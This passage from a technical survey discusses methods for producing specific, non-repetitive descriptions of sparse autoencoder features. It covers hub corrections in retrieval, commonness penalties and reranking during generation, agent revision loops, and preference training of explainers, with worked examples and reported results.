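The calculation starts from a table of the values $e^{S_{ij}/\tau}$. It rescales each row to the required total, then each column, and repeats both steps ten times. Each weight ends up as

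$$\pi_{ij} = e^{(S_{ij} + a_i + b_j)/\tau}.$$

For a given feature, $a_i$ is the same for every description, so the ranking again depends on the similarity and one adjustment per description. Pan and colleagues prove that inverted softmax solves the same problem with only the column totals fixed.

They tested the method on searches for the image that matches a caption, using CLIP without further training:

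| Data set | Plain | Inverted softmax | Sinkhorn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr30K | 58.8% | 66.8% | 69.3% |
| MS-COCO | 30.5% | 38.6% | 40.8% |

On Flickr30K, the skewness of the retrieval counts fell from 2.24 to 0.50 with inverted softmax and to 0.07 with Sinkhorn. However, every image there has five captions, so each should be retrieved equally often. This need not be true of features, because a dictionary may have a hundred features about plural nouns and only one about Dart.

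Suppose the worked example has a fourth feature, and "technical terms" is the right description for both it and feature 3. Feature 4 has a similarity of 0.62 to "technical terms" and 0.33 and 0.29 to the other two descriptions. Plain retrieval, subtracting the new column means and reversed ranking all choose the right description for feature 4. Subtracting the means leaves 0.005, −0.068 and −0.073. In reversed ranking, feature 4 ranks second for "technical terms" and third for the other two.

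If the descriptions must be used equally, each has to receive one and a third features. The total similarity is highest when features 1 to 3 keep their right descriptions, which leaves each description with room for another third of a feature. Feature 4 must then be divided equally among all three, so two thirds of its weight goes to wrong descriptions and the three tie. The entropy term reduces this effect. At $\tau = 0.1$, "technical terms" would keep slightly more than half of feature 4's weight and still rank first. But Pan and colleagues use $\tau = 0.01$, which enforces the balance much more strictly.

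With more features of this kind, balancing causes errors. Suppose that "technical terms" is also right for feature 5 (0.61, 0.34, 0.29) and feature 6 (0.61, 0.33, 0.30). Each description must now go to exactly two features, although "technical terms" is right for four. The best balanced assignment gives "Dart code" to feature 5 and "superscript tags" to feature 6. It gets four of the six features right, the same as plain retrieval, but its two errors are specific and false instead of vague. Subtracting the column means gets all six right.

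Reversed ranking also gives feature 6 the wrong description, because that feature ranks higher for "superscript tags" than for "technical terms". In general, if the same description is right for a hundred features, at least one of them must rank hundredth or lower for it, and that feature will get a wrong description if it ranks higher for any other.

Requiring each description to have only one match is even stricter. On Flickr30K, this reduced accuracy to 16.2 percent. Each image there has five captions, so one-to-one matching can be correct for at most a fifth of the captions. The Sinkhorn method allows unequal column totals, so a developer who knew how many features should receive each description could use those numbers as the totals. The developer could estimate them from frequencies in the training data, but this would reproduce any repetition in that data.

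### Choosing the reference features

For a retriever that describes SAE features, the reference set should be all the features from the same SAE, or a large random sample of them. This is easy because every feature already has a decoder direction. With about 16,000 features and 10,000 descriptions, the roughly 160 million similarities take up about 0.65 gigabytes at four bytes each. If the system uses a learned map to compare features with text, the reference features must go through the same map.

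The reference set needs to resemble the features the system will describe, because a description can be a hub for one kind of feature and not for another. For example, penalties measured on spelling features may poorly predict which descriptions are retrieved too often for code features.

Pan and colleagues measured the effect of a poor match. When their system didn't have the test captions in advance, it calculated the penalties from training captions. The table shows the results for two data sets, Flickr30K (images) and Didemo (videos).

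| Captions used for the penalties | Flickr30K | Didemo |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain retrieval) | 58.8% | 40.8% |
| Test captions | 69.3% | 48.0% |
| Training captions | 66.3% | 39.6% |
| Training captions, with training images or videos added | 67.1% | 41.3% |

Training captions preserved most of the gain on Flickr30K but made the results on Didemo worse than no correction. The last row shows the dual-bank method from the paper's title. It adds the training images or videos to the search set while calculating the penalties, so that the training captions have their own matches available, and removes them before the search. For features, the equivalent would be temporarily adding existing descriptions of the reference features to the bank. This recovers some of the loss, but a well-matched reference set is better.

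If a system uses the features it is currently describing as the reference set, the results also depend on which features are in the batch. Suppose it describes only features 3 and 4. The column means are then 0.625, 0.325 and 0.285. Subtracting them gives feature 4 a value of −0.005 for "technical terms" and 0.005 for each of the others. The correct description no longer ranks first, although neither feature 4's vector nor the bank has changed. Reversed ranking also fails, choosing "Dart code". CSLS with $K = 2$ still chooses "technical terms", because it subtracts only half of each average.

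Developers can avoid this by fixing the reference set and storing the penalties with the bank. Adding a description later leaves the other penalties unchanged under centering, inverted softmax or CSLS, but under Sinkhorn developers have to recalculate every penalty, because the method divides each feature's weight among all the descriptions.

The corrections also don't remove duplicates from the bank. If a hundred entries share the description "plural nouns", a penalty on one leaves the other 99 available.

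### When the right description is missing

No correction can retrieve a description that isn't in the bank. *CLIP-Dissect* tested different banks on neurons in the last layer of an image classifier, where each neuron's correct label is the name of a class. The similarity between the chosen label and the class name, measured with a sentence-embedding model, averaged 0.42 when the candidates were 3,000 common English words, 0.53 with 20,000 words and 0.97 when the candidates were the class names themselves.

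Correcting for hubs can make a missing description more harmful. Suppose the bank for the first four features doesn't include "superscript tags". The best available description for feature 2 is then "technical terms", which is vague but true. Subtracting the column means still selects it, and so does CSLS. But feature 2 ranks third for "technical terms" and second for "Dart code". Reversed ranking uses only these ranks, not the size of the differences in similarity, so it selects "Dart code" even though the similarity is only 0.35.

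A retriever therefore needs a way to give no answer. *CLIP-Dissect* suggests a cutoff on the similarity score. Human evaluators rated how well the descriptions matched the neurons' most activating images, from 0 to 1. The average rating was 0.75 for neurons above the cutoff and 0.53 for the rest. The researchers chose the cutoff from these same ratings, so the gap may be smaller on new neurons. In the two networks they studied, 22 and 30 percent of neurons fell below the cutoff.

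CSLS scores could serve the same purpose. *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compares the scores of words that have a translation with those of words that have none. The term $r_i$ does matter here, because the paper compares scores across different words rather than across candidates for one word.

For some subjects, building a good bank may be too difficult. For this reason, *MedSAE* (2025), which studies a medical image model, uses a language model to summarize the activating images instead of matching features to a fixed vocabulary.

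### Tests on neurons and SAE features

No published study appears to have tested column scaling, reversed retrieval, CSLS or Sinkhorn normalization on SAE features. Methods that name features directly from their vectors tend to use plain retrieval. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) proposes naming each feature of a CLIP SAE with the English word whose CLIP vector is most similar to the feature's decoder direction. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adopts this method and adds a check on whether the names are valid. In one SAE, 140 concepts passed this check.

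Something equivalent to inverted softmax has been in use for image neurons since 2022, though under another name. The standard scoring function in *CLIP-Dissect* is

$$\log p(t \mid B_k) - \lambda \log\Big(\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j \in C} p(t \mid B_j)\Big).$$

Here $p(t \mid B_k)$ measures how well description $t$ fits the images that activate neuron $k$ most, according to CLIP, and $C$ is the set of neurons in the layer. The second term penalizes descriptions that fit many neurons. The researchers use $\lambda = 1$, which makes the formula the logarithm of an inverted softmax plus a constant. In that softmax, the similarity $S_{kt}$ is $\log p(t \mid B_k)$, $\beta$ is 1, and the reference set is the layer's neurons. The researchers derived the formula from information theory, not as a remedy for hubs.

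The function assigned the right class name to 76.8 percent of last-layer neurons, averaged over four sets of images, compared with 10.4 percent for cosine similarity. Most of this gain probably doesn't come from the penalty, because cosine similarity also gives too much weight to images that don't activate the neuron. A function that compares rank orders, with no penalty for common descriptions, reached 68.4 percent, and a simpler function with the penalty reached 61.2 percent. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) likewise reports that cosine similarity does nearly as well as the standard function when the values are cubed to emphasize strong activations. The last layer is also an easy case for the penalty, because it has exactly one neuron per class.

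The standard function may not prevent repetition in other layers. In the test described earlier, CLIP-Dissect gave 64 neurons only 22 different words. If that test used the standard settings, the penalty was already in place.

Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, did test a correction on SAE features, but it compares a feature with its own near misses and not with other features. For each image $x^+$ that activates the feature, they find a similar image $x^-$ that activates it only weakly, and remove what the two have in common:

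$$\mathbf{v} = \phi(x^+) - \gamma\,\langle \phi(x^+), \phi(x^-)\rangle\,\phi(x^-).$$

Here $\phi$ is the image's CLIP vector, scaled to length one, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction. The method combines these vectors over 30 pairs of images and retrieves the closest label from a list of class names.

A label's score is the feature's average activation on images generated from that label, as a percentage of the feature's maximum activation. On 200 features from a Top-K SAE, the method scored 57.2 percent, compared with 53.2 for CLIP-Dissect and 50.4 for SemanticLens, a similar method that doesn't use near misses. The correction changed one feature's label from "spider" to the more accurate "spider web". But it changed another's from "elephant" to "elephant tree", a plant, because the near misses were other animals and the correction removed most of what the images showed about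 animals. Halving $\gamma$ gave "African elephant" instead.

Bouanani and colleagues raised the score further, from 57.2 to 62.0 percent, by adding labels to the bank that a vision-language model proposed from both the activating images and the near misses. Including near misses also made the proposed labels more varied. In a related experiment on 200 features, such models proposed an average of 529 distinct labels out of 600 when they saw both kinds of image, and 390 when they saw only activating images. The researchers don't report how often retrieval then gave the same label to different features.

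The most direct test of a hub correction would be to run CLIP-Dissect on the same SAE features with $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 1$, changing nothing else. If the penalty helps, it should increase the number of distinct descriptions without making them less accurate.

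## Choosing more specific descriptions during generation

Developers can get more specific descriptions from a trained explainer that generates text, even though it has no description bank to correct. The explainer assigns a probability to every phrase it could write, so they can discount phrases that are likely for almost any feature. They can also generate several candidate descriptions and keep the one that does best on a test.

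### Discounting common descriptions

Normally an explainer aims for the description $d$ with the highest probability given the vector $\mathbf{v}$. With the discount, it looks for

$$\arg\max_d\,\big[\log p(d \mid \mathbf{v}) - \lambda \log p(d)\big].$$

Here $p(d)$ is how likely the description is for a feature in general, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015) introduced this method for dialogue models that kept giving bland replies such as "I don't know".

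Suppose a feature responds to Dart code and an explainer assigns the invented probabilities below. The last three columns show the scores, calculated with natural logarithms.

| Description | $p(d \mid \mathbf{v})$ | $p(d)$ | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "technical terms" | 0.20 | 0.15 | **−1.61** | −0.66 | 0.29 |
| "Dart code" | 0.12 | 0.001 | −2.12 | **1.33** | 4.79 |
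| a wrong, rare phrase | 0.002 | 0.000001 | −6.21 | 0.69 | **7.60** |

The generic description scores highest without a penalty. "Dart code" scores highest for any $\lambda$ between about 0.10 and 0.59, and above that the wrong phrase does.

To see why a strong penalty fails, we can rewrite the score with Bayes' rule. Apart from a constant, it equals

$$(1-\lambda)\log p(d \mid \mathbf{v}) + \lambda \log p(\mathbf{v} \mid d).$$

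At $\lambda = 1$, the only thing that matters is $p(\mathbf{v} \mid d)$, the probability that the description came from this feature. In a dictionary of 16,000 equally likely features, that probability is 12.5 percent for the wrong phrase, 0.75 percent for "Dart code" and 0.008 percent for "technical terms". The wrong phrase best identifies which vector the explainer received, but it does so as a code word would, without giving a reader any correct information about the feature.

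The penalty also depends on wording. An odd phrasing of "Dart code" has a lower $p(d)$ than the plain one, so a strong penalty can favor the odd phrasing. If an explainer uses ten paraphrases of "technical terms" equally often, each has only a tenth of their combined probability and gets a smaller penalty.

### Estimating how common a description is

One estimate of $p(d)$ is the average probability of the description over a reference set of $N$ features:

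$$p(d) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} p(d \mid \mathbf{v}_n).$$

With this estimate and $\lambda = 1$, the score ranks descriptions exactly as inverted softmax does in retrieval. The estimate requires a lot of computation, since checking ten candidates against 1,000 reference features takes 10,000 probability calculations, but developers can store the results for common phrases. If the reference set includes the target feature, the average can't fall below $p(d \mid \mathbf{v})/N$. At $\lambda = 1$ this caps the score at $\log N$, or 6.91 for 1,000 features, which slightly limits how much the score can favor very rare phrases.

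The estimate that needs less compute is the probability that the explainer writes $d$ with the vector removed. It takes one calculation per candidate. Developers have to remove the vector completely, because Meng and colleagues found that an explainer can learn to read even a very weak one.

The two estimates can differ widely because an explainer's default answer may not be its most common one. One adapter that Pepper and colleagues trained wrote "references to specific locations and their characteristics" when it received no vector. An explainer with that default might rarely write "technical terms" without a vector, yet use it for thousands of software features. If the probability of "technical terms" without a vector were only 0.002 and the other numbers in the example stayed the same, the score of "technical terms" at $\lambda = 0.5$ would rise to 1.50, and it would beat "Dart code"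 again.

Averaging is therefore better when a phrase is common within one region of meaning. Removing the vector heavily penalizes the explainer's default answer, even if few features in the reference set receive it. But if the explainer always had a vector during training, its probabilities without one may be arbitrary.

### The precedent of MILAN

The best evidence for the penalty comes from image networks. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez et al., 2022) used the penalty in MILAN, a system that describes single neurons. MILAN represents each neuron by the 15 images that activate it most, with the activating regions marked, rather than by the neuron's vector.

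To train MILAN, the researchers had three people describe each of about 20,000 neurons in seven networks. An image-captioning model learned $p(d \mid E)$, the probability of a description $d$ given the marked images $E$. A separate language model learned $p(d)$ from the text of the descriptions alone. This third way to estimate $p(d)$ measures how common a phrase is in the training data, not in the explainer's own output.

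Searching directly for the highest score produced clumsy text, because the penalty also discourages ordinary words such as "the". Hernandez and colleagues therefore had the captioning model propose 50 likely descriptions and used the penalty only to rerank them, with $\lambda = 0.2$. In the Dart example, "Dart code" would rank first at this setting with a score of −0.74, followed by "technical terms" at −1.23 and the wrong phrase at −3.45.

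They tested the penalty by leaving one network out of the training data, describing its neurons with and without the penalty, and comparing the results with the human descriptions. They measured agreement with BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words in two texts and is higher when the meanings are closer.

| Network left out | Without penalty | With penalty | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
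| AlexNet, trained on ImageNet | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| AlexNet, trained on Places | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| ResNet, trained on ImageNet | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| ResNet, trained on Places | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.17 |

The penalty helped on all four networks, by 0.05 on average. This is encouraging for unseen features, since the system had no training data from the network it was describing. But MILAN agreed with people more than people agreed with one another (last column), which is a reason for caution. The two figures may not be strictly comparable. A short, typical description may also match a person's description more easily than another person's specific one does. If so, higher agreement is only weak evidence of greater specificity.

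MILAN also generalized to harder cases, though these tests did not compare it with a version without the penalty. It scored 0.34 on a vision transformer after training only on convolutional networks. It also scored 0.34 on image generators after training on classifiers, and 0.27 on classifiers after training on generators.

MILAN's descriptions were still much less varied than people's. Across all the generalization tests, MILAN generated 51,585 descriptions using about 1,000 different words, while the roughly 60,000 human descriptions used about 4,600. MILAN's descriptions were also shorter, averaging 2.7 words against 4.5. Hernandez and colleagues don't count repeated descriptions, so the penalty's effect on collapse itself is unknown.

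MILAN still gave vague descriptions when a neuron responded to something absent from the training data. For example, it described a neuron for sea life as "similar color patterns". Reranking can't fix this if none of the 50 candidates mentions the sea. A better captioning model may help more in such cases. *DeViL* (2023) reports average BERTScores of 0.381 and 0.382 for two other models trained on the same descriptions, compared with 0.362 for MILAN. *CoSy* (2024) points out that MILAN is also limited because it depends on a specially collected set of human descriptions.

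### Choosing the candidate that identifies the feature

A description is specific if someone can use it to pick out its feature from similar ones. Reranking by reversed identification tests this directly:

1. The explainer generates several candidates, for instance ten.
2. The developer finds seven features similar to the target and collects a few activating texts for all eight.
3. A second model reads one candidate and the eight unlabeled groups of texts, and estimates which group the candidate describes.
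4. The developer keeps the candidate that gives the right group the highest probability.

If the eight features respond to eight programming languages and the target responds to Dart, "programming code" fits them all, so it gives the target a probability of about one in eight. "Dart code" should give it a much higher probability. The wrong phrase from the earlier example should give it a low one, because the second model scores the phrase by its plain meaning, without access to the explainer's probabilities. This is the method's main advantage over a strong commonness penalty. The method resembles reversed retrieval from a fixed bank, except that the candidates are new for each feature. McCann's discrimination score could serve as the test in steps 3 and 4.

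The similar features are essential, and they get easier to find as dictionaries grow. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* cites a "San Francisco" feature that appeared once in an SAE with 1 million features, but became two features in an SAE with 4 million and eleven in one with 34 million. The description "San Francisco" would identify the feature in the smallest SAE but would fit all eleven features in the largest.

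Sampling more candidates also makes a specific description more likely to appear. If the explainer writes "Dart code" with a probability of 0.12, the chance that it appears at least once is 72 percent in 10 random samples and 96 percent in 25. Greedy decoding would never produce it, because "technical terms" is more likely.

Identification can reward descriptions that are too narrow. "Asynchronous functions in Dart" would distinguish a general Dart feature from features for other languages, although it covers only part of what activates the feature. A developer should also check that the winning candidate fits most of the activating texts. For near-duplicate features, the test may reward a description based on an accidental detail of the sample texts.

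The method also needs activating texts. With five 32-token texts for each of the eight features, the second model would process about 1,300 tokens per candidate, or 13,000 for ten candidates. A version without texts would calculate $p(d \mid \mathbf{v})$ for all eight vectors and divide the target's value by the sum. But this amounts to a commonness penalty with $\lambda = 1$ and the eight features as the reference set, so it has the same problem with code words.

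A simpler approach for prompted models is to describe similar items together. *ADAG* (2026) gives a model every group of neurons that needs a label in one prompt and tells it to make the labels different where possible, while allowing similar labels for similar groups. A whole SAE dictionary would not fit into one prompt, but a set of neighboring features would.

### Reranking by predicted activations

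Researchers have also tested reranking candidates by how well each one predicts a feature's activity. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) described all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini to describe a neuron from 10 to 20 activating texts and sampled 25 candidates each time. A second fine-tuned model then predicted the neuron's activity from each candidate, and they kept the candidate whose predictions correlated best with the real activity.

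A smaller pool for one neuron shows why this helps:

| Candidate (shortened) | Score |
|---|---|
| technical or context-specific words | 0.04 |
| capital letters, especially "A" and "B" | 0.28 |
| word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" | 0.86 |
| terms related to technical information or official documents | 0.01 |
| mentions of stability, reliability or quality | 0.08 |

Two of the five candidates are vague enough that they could fit thousands of neurons, and both scored close to zero. Sampling only one description could easily have produced one of them. On a sample of neurons that people also described by hand, the automatic descriptions averaged 0.61 and the human ones 0.55. The method costs about $0.046 per neuron, or roughly $21,000 for the whole model.

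The score detects irrelevant descriptions better than overly broad ones. Choi and colleagues calculate it from 20 strongly activating texts and five random ones, which they include to penalize broad descriptions. But random texts rarely contain anything close to the feature. EleutherAI notes that if a feature responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", a model that predicts activity on every "stop" can still achieve a high correlation.

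*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) combines several measures through a vote in which each measure ranks the candidate descriptions from three explanation methods. The researchers then discard any feature whose winning description scores below a minimum, so that they don't present the best of several bad descriptions as a good one.

### Agents that test and revise descriptions

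Reranking only chooses among existing candidates, but an agent can also write test texts, check whether they activate the feature, and revise the description. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (OpenAI, 2023) reports an early version of this method, in which scores improved when GPT-4 proposed counterexamples and then revised its descriptions based on the resulting activations.

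*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a longer loop. GPT-5 reads the ten texts that most strongly activate a feature and proposes several descriptions. For each description, it writes a test text, which the system runs through the target model to measure the feature's activation. GPT-5 then accepts, rejects or revises the description, or tries another text. Finally, it combines the accepted descriptions into one.

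For one feature in Qwen3-4B, a single pass produced the broad description "English negative contractions using 'n't'". SAGE's loop tested "won't" and "don't", found no activation, and narrowed the description to the ending of "can't". If there had been separate features for "won't" and "don't", the original description would have fit all three.

Han and colleagues compared SAGE with single-pass descriptions that GPT-5 wrote from the same kind of evidence. Generative accuracy is the share of texts written from a description that activate the feature to at least half of its highest recorded activation. Predictive accuracy is the correlation between predicted and real activations on other texts. The table shows their results, averaged over four layers per model.

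| Model | Generative, single pass | Generative, SAGE | Predictive, single pass | Predictive, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

Generative accuracy roughly doubled, while predictive accuracy rose much less. SAGE had an advantage on the generative test because it revises descriptions until texts written from them activate the feature. The sample was small, with ten features per layer and 120 in all. Some of the new descriptions are specific but hard to read, such as an "m-final subword detector" with a "vowel+m hierarchy".

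SAGE used about 26,500 tokens per turn with ten initial descriptions. Even one turn for each of 16,000 features would take more than 420 million tokens.

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) tested a similar loop on more features, but its results are less convincing than they look. The agent starts from a single-pass description and revises it up to four times. For each version, it writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't. It then ranks all the versions by seven measures.

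A revised description ranked first for 63.5 percent of features with GPT-4o mini, 79.2 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83.3 percent with Claude 4 Sonnet. But up to four revisions were ranked against one original, and if all five descriptions were equally good, a revision would rank first 80 percent of the time. Gemini and Claude are close to that figure, and GPT-4o mini is well below it. With GPT-4o mini, the original ranked first more often than the description from any single round of revision. The chance level would be lower for features on which the agent stopped early, but the experiment still provides little evidence that revision helps on average.

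Revising the description clearly helped in some cases. For one feature, the single-pass description mentioned expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting. All four revisions added that the feature responds to informal French.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando measured the cost with GPT-4o mini on 26 features:

| | Calls to the model | Tokens | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 1 | 727 | 7 seconds | $0.0002 |
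| Agent | 13 | 16,867 | 176 seconds | $0.0061 |

At these rates, a million features would cost about $6,100 with the agent and about $200 with a single pass. With GPT-5.4, the estimated cost rises to about $0.12 per feature, or $124,000 per million.

Neither agent compares its description with those of other features, so two features could go through the whole loop and get the same description. Developers could reduce this risk by using texts that activate similar features as the negative tests. They could also reduce the computation needed by running an agent only on features whose descriptions repeat.

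### Trials on trained explainers

Most of these methods are untested on explainers that read feature vectors.

| Method | Tested on |
|---|---|
| Commonness penalty | A trained captioning model that reads images (Hernandez and colleagues) |
| Reranking by activation scores | A trained model that reads texts (Choi and colleagues) and trained adapters that read vectors (Pepper and colleagues) |
| Reversed identification | No known test as a way to choose feature descriptions |
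| Testing and revising | Prompted models (Han and colleagues; Marin-Llobet and Ferrando) |

In the most relevant trial, by Pepper and colleagues, choosing the best vector strength for each feature, instead of one strength for all, raised the hit rate of the adapter trained on capital letters from 42.8 to 60.7 percent. Some of this gain may be luck if the same texts were used both to choose the description and to score it. Still, the result shows that a trained explainer can often produce a better description than its first one.

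He and colleagues also score several candidates by the activations they produce, but only to create training data. Their explainer does no such selection at test time. Meng and colleagues use plain greedy decoding, with no penalty or reranking. They suggest that agents could write the training descriptions. Developers would then do the slow testing only once, and the explainer could describe new features from their vectors alone.

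## Training explainers to avoid vague descriptions

Supervised training rewards an explainer for reproducing existing descriptions, including vague ones. Developers can add a second stage that rewards the explainer based on how well its descriptions work, for example how strongly texts written from a description activate the feature.

### Preference training on activations

He and colleagues trained their explainer, SAEExplainer, in this way. For layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, the steps were:

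1. Fine-tune the explainer on 20,000 features and their Neuronpedia descriptions.
2. Take 10,000 other features and sample six varied descriptions of each.
3. Have another model write four short texts from each description.
4. Run the texts through Llama and record how strongly they activate the feature.
5. Pick a better and a worse description of each feature, and train the explainer to prefer the better one.
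6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 once with the improved explainer and the same features.

The score of a description $e$ is the highest activation that any of its four texts $t$ produces:

$$s(e) = \max_{t} a_t.$$

A feature stays in the training set only if its best description reaches a minimum activation and its worst scores at least 10 percent lower than the best. The preferred description $e^+$ is the one with the highest score. The rejected one is the best of those that score at least 15 percent lower:

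$$e^- = \arg\max_{e:\; s(e)\,\le\, 0.85\, s(e^+)} s(e).$$

If no description scores that much lower, the rule takes the lowest-scoring one.

If the six scores are 9, 8, 7, 3, 0 and 0, the preferred description is the one that scores 9 and the rejected one is the one that scores 7, because 8 is too close to 9. He et al. describe their negatives as plausible descriptions that fail to activate the feature, but the rule picks a description that scores zero only when no nonzero score is far enough below the top one. Many generic candidates probably score zero and never enter a pair. The rule also drops every feature for which all six descriptions fail, and these may include the features that always get a default answer.

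The training method is direct preference optimization (DPO). It compares the explainer $\pi$ with a frozen copy $\pi_0$ from the start of the round:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(e^+ \mid \mathbf{v})}{\pi_0(e^+ \mid \mathbf{v})} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(e^- \mid \mathbf{v})}{\pi_0(e^- \mid \mathbf{v})}\right)\right].$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ controls how close the explainer stays to the copy. The loss falls when the preferred description becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. Cross-entropy only raises the probability of a reference description, whereas DPO also trains the explainer to avoid the rejected description.

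### Gains over the supervised stage

The table shows results for 300 unseen features. Generative accuracy again measures how often texts written from a description strongly activate the feature. The input score is the share of features for which texts written to match the description activate the feature more than unrelated texts do. The output score is the share of features for which a judge can recognize the texts that Llama wrote while the researchers amplified the feature.

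| Descriptions | Generative accuracy | Input score | Output score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia default | 33.9% | 49.0% | 69.3% |
| GPT-5 | 54.5% | 63.3% | 70.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.7% | 61.3% | 71.7% |
| SAEExplainer | 58.4% | 68.0% | 76.0% |

The lead over Neuronpedia in generative accuracy is 24.5 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 20.2 to 28.8. The lead over Claude is 2.7 points, which could be due to chance.

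Most of the gain came from the first round of preference training, which raised generative accuracy by 26 points, the input score by 20 and the output score by 5. The supervised version's generative accuracy must therefore have been about 32 percent or less, roughly the same as that of the Neuronpedia descriptions it was trained to imitate.

For one feature, the supervised explainer wrote "references to naval ships and their specifications", and none of the texts written from this description activated the feature. After one round, the description mentioned shipbuilding, ship classes and the ships' fates, and 80 percent of the texts activated the feature. After two rounds, it was about "shipbuilding and commissioning, particularly for ships of the Royal Navy", including cancellations, and every text activated the feature.

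Training a model of this size takes little compute, 9 to 11 hours on a single A100 graphics processor. The supervised stage takes about an hour, as does each of the two rounds of DPO, and collecting the preference data takes three to four hours per round.

### Why the highest activation favors narrow descriptions

Suppose a feature activates at about 7 on all Dart code, but at about 9 on mentions of Dart's Zone class. Texts written from the description "Dart code" would then score 7, and texts written from "the Zone class in Dart" would score 9. "Dart code" is the better description, but it scores 22 percent lower, so it can become the rejected example, and training then makes it less likely. Averaging the four activations would not help, because the narrow description would still have the higher average. The problem is that the score does not measure how many of the feature's real activating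 texts a description covers.

Taking the maximum also lets some broad descriptions through, since only one of the four texts has to work. If one in twenty texts written from the description "programming code" used Dart, there would be a 19 percent chance that at least one of four did.

He et al. found signs of narrowing when they varied the number of candidate descriptions per feature on Gemma-2-9B. More candidates mean stronger selection for high activations. As the number increased from 2 to 6 to 10, generative accuracy rose each time and the output score fell, though they describe the changes as fairly small. They conclude that selecting for maximum activation loses some of a feature's broader meaning, and they settled on six candidates. The evidence is indirect, because the output score measures how a feature affects what the model writes rather than the range of texts that activate it.

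A test with people suggests that the narrowing isn't severe. Three annotators read a description and two similar texts, then chose the text that activated the feature. On average, they were right for 43.7 of 50 features with SAEExplainer's descriptions, compared with 40.7 with Claude's and 31.0 with Neuronpedia's. The activating texts were real examples, so the descriptions can't have fit only invented ones. But these texts activated the features strongly, and a narrow description is most likely to cover strong examples.

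Preference training of this kind still handles each feature separately. If the description "plural nouns" produces texts that activate a hundred features, it can be preferred for all of them. Even so, the finished explainer did much better than Neuronpedia in the collision analysis.

### Repetition after preference training

Zhao and colleagues applied DPO to a model that reconstructs a short text from a single activation. Their reward has three parts. For the first two, a second model uses only the reconstruction to answer one question about the gist of the original text and one about a detail, and a judge grades both answers. The third part measures how many proper nouns and numbers the reconstruction shares with the original.

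These results are for a Llama-3.1-8B model that reads its own activations. An output counts as repetitive if at least half of its four-word sequences are repeats.

| Stage | Gist | Detail | Repetitive outputs | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.415 | 0.500 | 0.6% | 27 words |
| One round of DPO | 0.480 | 0.541 | 16.3% | 43 words |
| Four rounds of DPO | 0.593 | 0.624 | 28.4% | 49 words |

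The reconstructions preserved more of the original, but more than a quarter of them were repetitive, even though Zhao and colleagues never used a repetitive output as the preferred example. The reward has no length penalty, which may encourage a model to keep writing, sometimes after it has nothing new to add. The model had not collapsed, since it still produced different outputs for different inputs.

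Early training can improve explanations with little added repetition. When the smaller Qwen3-4B read activations from Mistral-Small-24B, one round of training raised the gist score from 0.363 to 0.472, while repetitive outputs rose only from 0.5 to 2.0 percent. After five rounds, they reached 30.3 percent. Stopping early therefore limits repetition but gives up later gains. Feature descriptions are much shorter than these reconstructions and leave less room for repeated text, but He and colleagues don't report a repetition rate.

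In a control experiment, fine-tuning Qwen3-4B only on the preferred outputs raised its gist score from 0.254 to 0.257, whereas DPO with the same reward, which also trains on the rejected outputs, raised it to 0.334. This suggests that feature explainers may improve less from removing bad descriptions from their training data than from training on them as rejected examples.

### Rebuilding the vector from its description

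A different approach scores a description by whether a second model can rebuild the original vector from it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained pairs of models in this way. A verbalizer turns an activation $\mathbf{h}$ into a text $z$, and a reconstructor $R$ turns the text back into a vector. Both learn to reduce

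$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{h} - R(z)\|^2.$$

This objective penalizes shared descriptions directly. If several vectors get the same text, the reconstructor can return only one vector for all of them, and the best choice is their average. For $n$ perpendicular vectors of length one, the average has a squared length of $1/n$, so the mean error is

$$1 - \frac{1}{n}.$$

The error is 0.5 when two perpendicular features share a description and 0.99 when a hundred do. For two near-duplicates with a cosine similarity of 0.9, it is only 0.05. The error from sharing a description is therefore much larger when the features are unrelated than when they are alike, a distinction the cross-entropy loss does not make.

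The calculation applies to decoder directions, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained on activations from ordinary text. They first fine-tuned both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation. After this fine-tuning, the reconstructions explained 30 to 40 percent of the variance in the activations. Reinforcement learning then raised the figure to between 60 and 80 percent.

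Without the warm start, some runs produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. The researchers also added a penalty to keep the text readable. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains that this penalty measures how far the verbalizer's next-token probabilities have moved since the warm start. The penalty also preserves habits of wording. The style of Claude's summaries persisted through training, and stock phrases in the warm-start data could too.

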